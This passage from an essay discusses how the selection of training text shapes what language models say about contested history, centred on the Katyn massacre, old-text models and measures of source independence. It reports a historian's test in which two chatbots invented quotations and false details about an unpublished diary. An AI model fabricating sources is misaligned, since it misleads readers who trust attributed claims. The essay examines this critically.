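The last of these comes from "Ten Centuries of Polish Russophobia", an exhibition that opened at the Katyn memorial complex on 10 April 2026, as Lezon (2026) reports in *Moscow sparks outrage with 'Polish Russophobia' show at Katyn massacre site*. Notes from Poland's *Russia installs exhibition on Polish Russophobia outside Katyn cemetery* (2026) reports that Vladimir Medinsky, who co-wrote Russia's school history textbooks, chairs the society that organised the exhibition. The German historian Klaus Gestwa, quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Niemiecki historyk oburzony tym, jak Putin potraktował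 Katyń* (2026), says the display turns victims into perpetrators.

The most accurate official texts from Moscow therefore fall between the oldest and the newest. A developer who gave more weight to Russian text from before 2022, to avoid wartime propaganda, would favour the admissions of 1990 and 2010 but also 47 years of denials.

Older English-language text is better on Katyn, but not consistently. A committee of the US Congress blamed the Soviet Union in 1952. But during the war, the British and American governments had publicly accepted their Soviet ally's account and suppressed reports by their own officials that pointed to Soviet guilt.

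The earliest public account was right about who killed the prisoners, but it came from Nazi Germany, which used it as propaganda. The evidence settles the question. Nothing found on the bodies had a date later than spring 1940, more than a year before German troops arrived. Another group of the prisoners is buried at Mednoye, which Germany never occupied. The Soviet leadership's order of 5 March 1940 to kill the prisoners also survives. IPN's *The continued fight for the truth about the Katyn Massacre* (2026) puts the number killed under it at at least 21,768. IPN is a Polish state institute, so its account needs the same scrutiny as Moscow's, but Soviet documents support it on this point.

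### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a chosen date. They mostly wanted to study forecasting, language or past attitudes rather than avoid government revisions, but their models show the drawbacks of strongly favouring old text.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. FineWeb has about 280 times as much text. Books from Harvard Library's collections supplied 97.7% of the corpus, and most of the rest was British. Such a model would learn about the British Empire's wars mainly from British and American authors and hardly at all from the people the empire conquered.

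The researchers warn that TypewriterLM may produce content that people now find offensive. Talkie has the same problem. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes it as a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares using it to talking to an educated gentleman of the imperial era, "amazingly well-read, and yet full of bad ideas".

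These models also do poorly on questions about the periods they come from. Luo and colleagues asked them about events from Wikipedia's timelines, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate information that wasn't in the question. The better of two tuned versions of TypewriterLM got 6.2% of events before its cutoff right, and the tuned version of Talkie got 34.5%. The small corpora and models probably explain much of this, so the results don't show that old books are bad sources. But a developer who relied on old books alone would get a much weaker model.

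Even the dates of old text can be wrong. TypewriterLM's answers showed some knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a library catalogue that dates a journal by the year it began, so their filter had let through later volumes of journals founded before 1913. Another model, Talkie, could name the American president of 1936.

Scanning can also change an old text. A program has to convert the page images into words, and some modern AI programs insert present-day facts when they do this. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Talkie's developers avoided such programs for that reason. A developer who wants a fixed copy should therefore keep the page images as well as the text.

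Asking an ordinary chatbot to ignore recent sources is no substitute for training a model on old ones. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date doesn't reliably remove what it learned later. Someone who asks for an account of Ukraine's history "as of 2013" may still get wording from 2023.

Old text from a country under foreign rule needs particular care. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Russia, Prussia and Austria ruled Poland for most of the nineteenth century and censored what Poles published, so favouring this text would replace the influence of today's governments with that of those three empires.

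*Wieszcz-XIX* also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A model with the 1946 cutoff could have learned from the Soviet commission's report on Katyn, but not from the 1952 congressional inquiry or the 1990 admission.

### Early sources and primary sources

The name Ranke-4B presumably refers to Leopold von Ranke, a nineteenth-century German historian who urged colleagues to work from original documents, which historians call *primary sources*. These come from participants in events, witnesses, or institutions that recorded their own actions. An *early source* is one written soon after the event. Many sources are both, but the difference is crucial in the case of Katyn.

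The execution order of March 1940 is a primary source, but it stayed secret for half a century. The Soviet commission's report was public by 1944, but the commission's members had not seen the shootings and relied on planted evidence. A filter that favours early publication dates would keep the report and drop the order. The order looks even newer on the web, where scans of it first appeared in 2010.

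Whether a source is primary also depends on the question. The commission's report is poor evidence of who killed the prisoners but excellent evidence of how the Soviet government hid the crime. Historians therefore practise *source criticism*, which means asking not only when a document was made but also who made it, why, and how its author could have known what it says.

In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), the historian Jordan Sand gives the example of a diary by a 16-year-old Japanese schoolgirl, whom Sand calls Setsuko S. In August 1944 she wrote about the Battle of Saipan, which had ended the month before. The diary is a primary source for what a patriotic teenager felt and read at home, but it is at best a third-hand source for the battle. She was summarising a Japanese newspaper's version of an American report, and Japanese newspapers had exaggerated what the Americans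 wrote.

Sand asked three chatbots what the girl had written about Saipan. Her family had printed the diary privately and it was not online. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no public record of the diary. ChatGPT invented quotations. Gemini Pro wrongly described her as a typist on Saipan and gave her diary's opening words as "Now begins our cave life", which come from a Japanese soldier's diary that popular websites often quote.

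Sand concludes that chatbots flatten history by relying on the most popular sources and losing minority voices. One question to three chatbots is weak evidence for a general claim, and no choice of training text could have supplied a diary that wasn't online. But the invented details fit Sand's explanation, because both chatbots that supplied them put the girl in the battle, the subject of most English writing that links Japan to Saipan. Adding more primary sources to a corpus would not prevent this kind of error if the model still blended them with better-known ones.

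### Why independent agreement is evidence

The case for variety starts from the fact that separate witnesses rarely make the same mistake. The French mathematician Condorcet gave a version of this argument in 1785. Suppose that each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and the advantage grows with the size of the group:

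| Voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The right-hand column shows that when most sources on a subject are more likely to be wrong than right, counting more of them makes the result worse. This could easily happen in a language whose publishers all work under the same censor.

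The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, questions the assumption that sources are independent. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers make the view more common, but they give an outsider no further reason to accept it. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four are uncritically repeating the same story.

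Probability theory shows how much a second source adds. Suppose that a newspaper would report a massacre with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it didn't. Its report multiplies the odds that the massacre happened by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The effect of a second report depends on how the second newspaper works:

| Second newspaper | Chance it agrees if the first report is true | Chance it agrees if the first report is false | Both reports together multiply the odds by |
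|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints everything | 1 | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Checks, and rejects half of false reports | 1 | 0.5 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Investigates independently | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

A newspaper that checks another paper's story before reprinting it isn't an independent source, but it still adds evidence because it sometimes refuses to print. A newspaper that has to print a government script can't refuse, so its agreement adds no evidence. Tucker's test of whether historians are free to reject an account rests on much the same idea.

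### The effective number of sources

A simple formula estimates how many independent sources a group of similar ones is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The sources count as *n* separate sources if they err independently (*r* = 0), but as only one if they all make the same errors (*r* = 1).

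The formula comes from averaging estimates of a number, such as a death toll. Random errors partly cancel in an average, but errors the sources share do not. If each estimate has variance *v*, the variance of the average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

| Articles | Average correlation | Effective number |
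|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.2 |

Ten fairly independent articles therefore provide almost five times as much evidence as a hundred near-copies. Publishing more near-copies adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / *r*.

Mixing the two groups without adjusting their weights gives a poor result. Suppose a corpus contains all 100 near-copies and all 10 independent articles, and the two groups' errors are unrelated. If every article counts equally, the 110 articles have an effective number of only 1.3, because the near-copies dominate the average. If the developer removes 99 of the near-copies, the remaining 11 articles have an effective number of 6.1, which makes the estimate much more reliable.

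The formula assumes that the sources' errors vary by the same amount and that every source gets equal weight. It suits numbers better than whole accounts of events. Most importantly, it measures scatter but not a bias that every source shares. If ten historians all relied on an official register that omitted half the dead, their average death toll would be far too low, even if they had otherwise worked independently.

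### Why independence is hard to measure

To use the formula, a developer has to estimate *r*, but nobody can observe the errors directly without knowing the truth. Comparing wording helps because it can reveal copied state scripts, but it misses articles that retell a script in new words or another language.

Shared mistakes are often better evidence of copying than shared wording. Scholars of old manuscripts have long used such mistakes to work out which scribe copied from which. Two scribes who both write a king's name correctly may have worked separately, but if both misspell it in the same odd way, one probably copied the other or both copied a third. Similarly, if forty websites give the same wrong date for a massacre, they probably have a common source.

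Sources can agree without having copied one another. Historians in many countries date the Katyn prisoners' deaths to 1940 because that is what the evidence shows. A program that treated every agreement as repetition would discount the best-established facts most heavily. Removing repeated facts from a whole corpus would also make models worse at recalling them, so it makes more sense to count independent sources only for disputed claims.

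Sources from different countries aren't necessarily independent. In 1944 the Soviet, British and American governments took the same side about Katyn. They had different political systems, but all three were at war with Germany and wanted to protect their alliance. Private publishers are not always more independent than governments. A hundred news sites may belong to one owner or take their stories from one agency.

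Some languages have too few independent publishers for a developer to assemble a varied set of sources. Text from exiles or foreign historians would help, but they may also share errors, because they often depend on the same few witnesses who managed to leave.

### Due weight and false balance

Even perfectly independent sources don't settle how much space each account should get. Under Wikipedia's principle of *due weight*, an article should represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold them. It need not mention a view that almost no reliable source supports.

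This rule guards against *false balance*, presenting a well-documented fact and its denial as if they had similar support. Someone who denies that the Soviet Union carried out the Katyn massacre may only need to persuade readers that historians disagree about who did it, not that Germany did. An answer that gave the Soviet and German explanations a paragraph each would create that impression, even if it reported every claim accurately.

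Due weight depends on judging correctly which sources are reliable. Administrators on Croatian Wikipedia gave known deniers' death tolls for Jasenovac the same weight as historians' estimates, which broke the rule while appearing to balance views. The rule can also fail when editors follow it. In 1975, editors who used only books published in the Soviet Union would have found almost no support for Soviet guilt at Katyn. Editors need to consider publications from places where authors could disagree.

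*Pluralistic AI* is a different approach, in which a model reflects a range of views instead of one. In 2024 the computer scientist Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three kinds. An "Overton" model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A "steerable" model answers from the viewpoint the user selects. A "distributional" model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population would.

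These proposals work better for questions about values than for questions of fact. People can reasonably disagree about whether a country should keep a dictator's statue, and a model that gave only one opinion would have too much influence. But if 60% of a country's people believed that Germany carried out the Katyn massacre, a distributional model of that country should give that answer 60% of the time. This would help someone studying public opinion but mislead someone studying the war. An Overton model would avoid the problem only if its developer had already decided that blaming Germany is not a reasonable answer.

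Disputes about history often mix facts and values. Russia regards the re-examination of the war in Poland and the Baltic states as an attack on its reputation as Europe's liberator, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland and Russia Can't Stop Arguing Over History* (2026). The society behind the Katyn exhibition says that more than 600,000 Soviet soldiers died liberating Poland. Poland doesn't call it a liberation because decades of communist rule followed, according to Notes from Poland. A model can fairly report both views of the word "liberation", but it should not present two views of who shot the prisoners at Katyn.

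### Saying who claims what, and why

A model could also avoid choosing sources by a fixed rule and instead report who makes a claim, since when, and on what evidence. An answer about Katyn might read:

The Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners in spring 1940, on an order that Stalin and other Soviet leaders signed on 5 March. The Soviet Union blamed Nazi Germany from 1943 until 1990, when it admitted responsibility. A Russian state-run society now claims there is "a German trace". The order contradicts this, and so does a burial site at Mednoye, which German forces never reached.

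The answer states the fact first and attributes only the denial. Opening with "Poland blames the Soviet Union, while some Russians blame Germany" would also name the sources, but it would suggest that the truth depends on nationality. Dates also help, because they show that Moscow accepted responsibility for years before a state body began to question it again.

Goldman's work on experts supports including the evidence. Agreement among experts is only one of five things Goldman says an outsider can use to choose between them. The others are their arguments, other people's assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past records. In 1943, the physical evidence could help an outsider choose between Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but their interests and past records could not, since both had strong motives to lie and had often done so.

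This approach takes more words, and a museum label has little room for the history of a denial. It can also publicise claims that few readers would otherwise meet. An answer about a genocide should usually mention a denial that a government now teaches, because readers may come across it elsewhere, but it doesn't need to list every denier. Deciding which claims to mention raises the problem of due weight again.

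A model's claims also need to be traceable to their sources. Source labels in training may help, but asking for attribution is risky when the model has no source. In Sand's test, ChatGPT invented quotations and attributed them to a real diary, and a reader might trust those more than a vague summary. A chatbot that can search should link to a saved copy of the document it relies on. If it can't find one, it should say so, as DeepSeek did.

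Attribution helps least with silent omissions. When NCERT removed mention of the ban on the RSS from its textbook, it made no competing claim that a model could attribute to it. Varied sources may still mention the ban, but only an earlier edition of the textbook can show that pupils used to learn about it.
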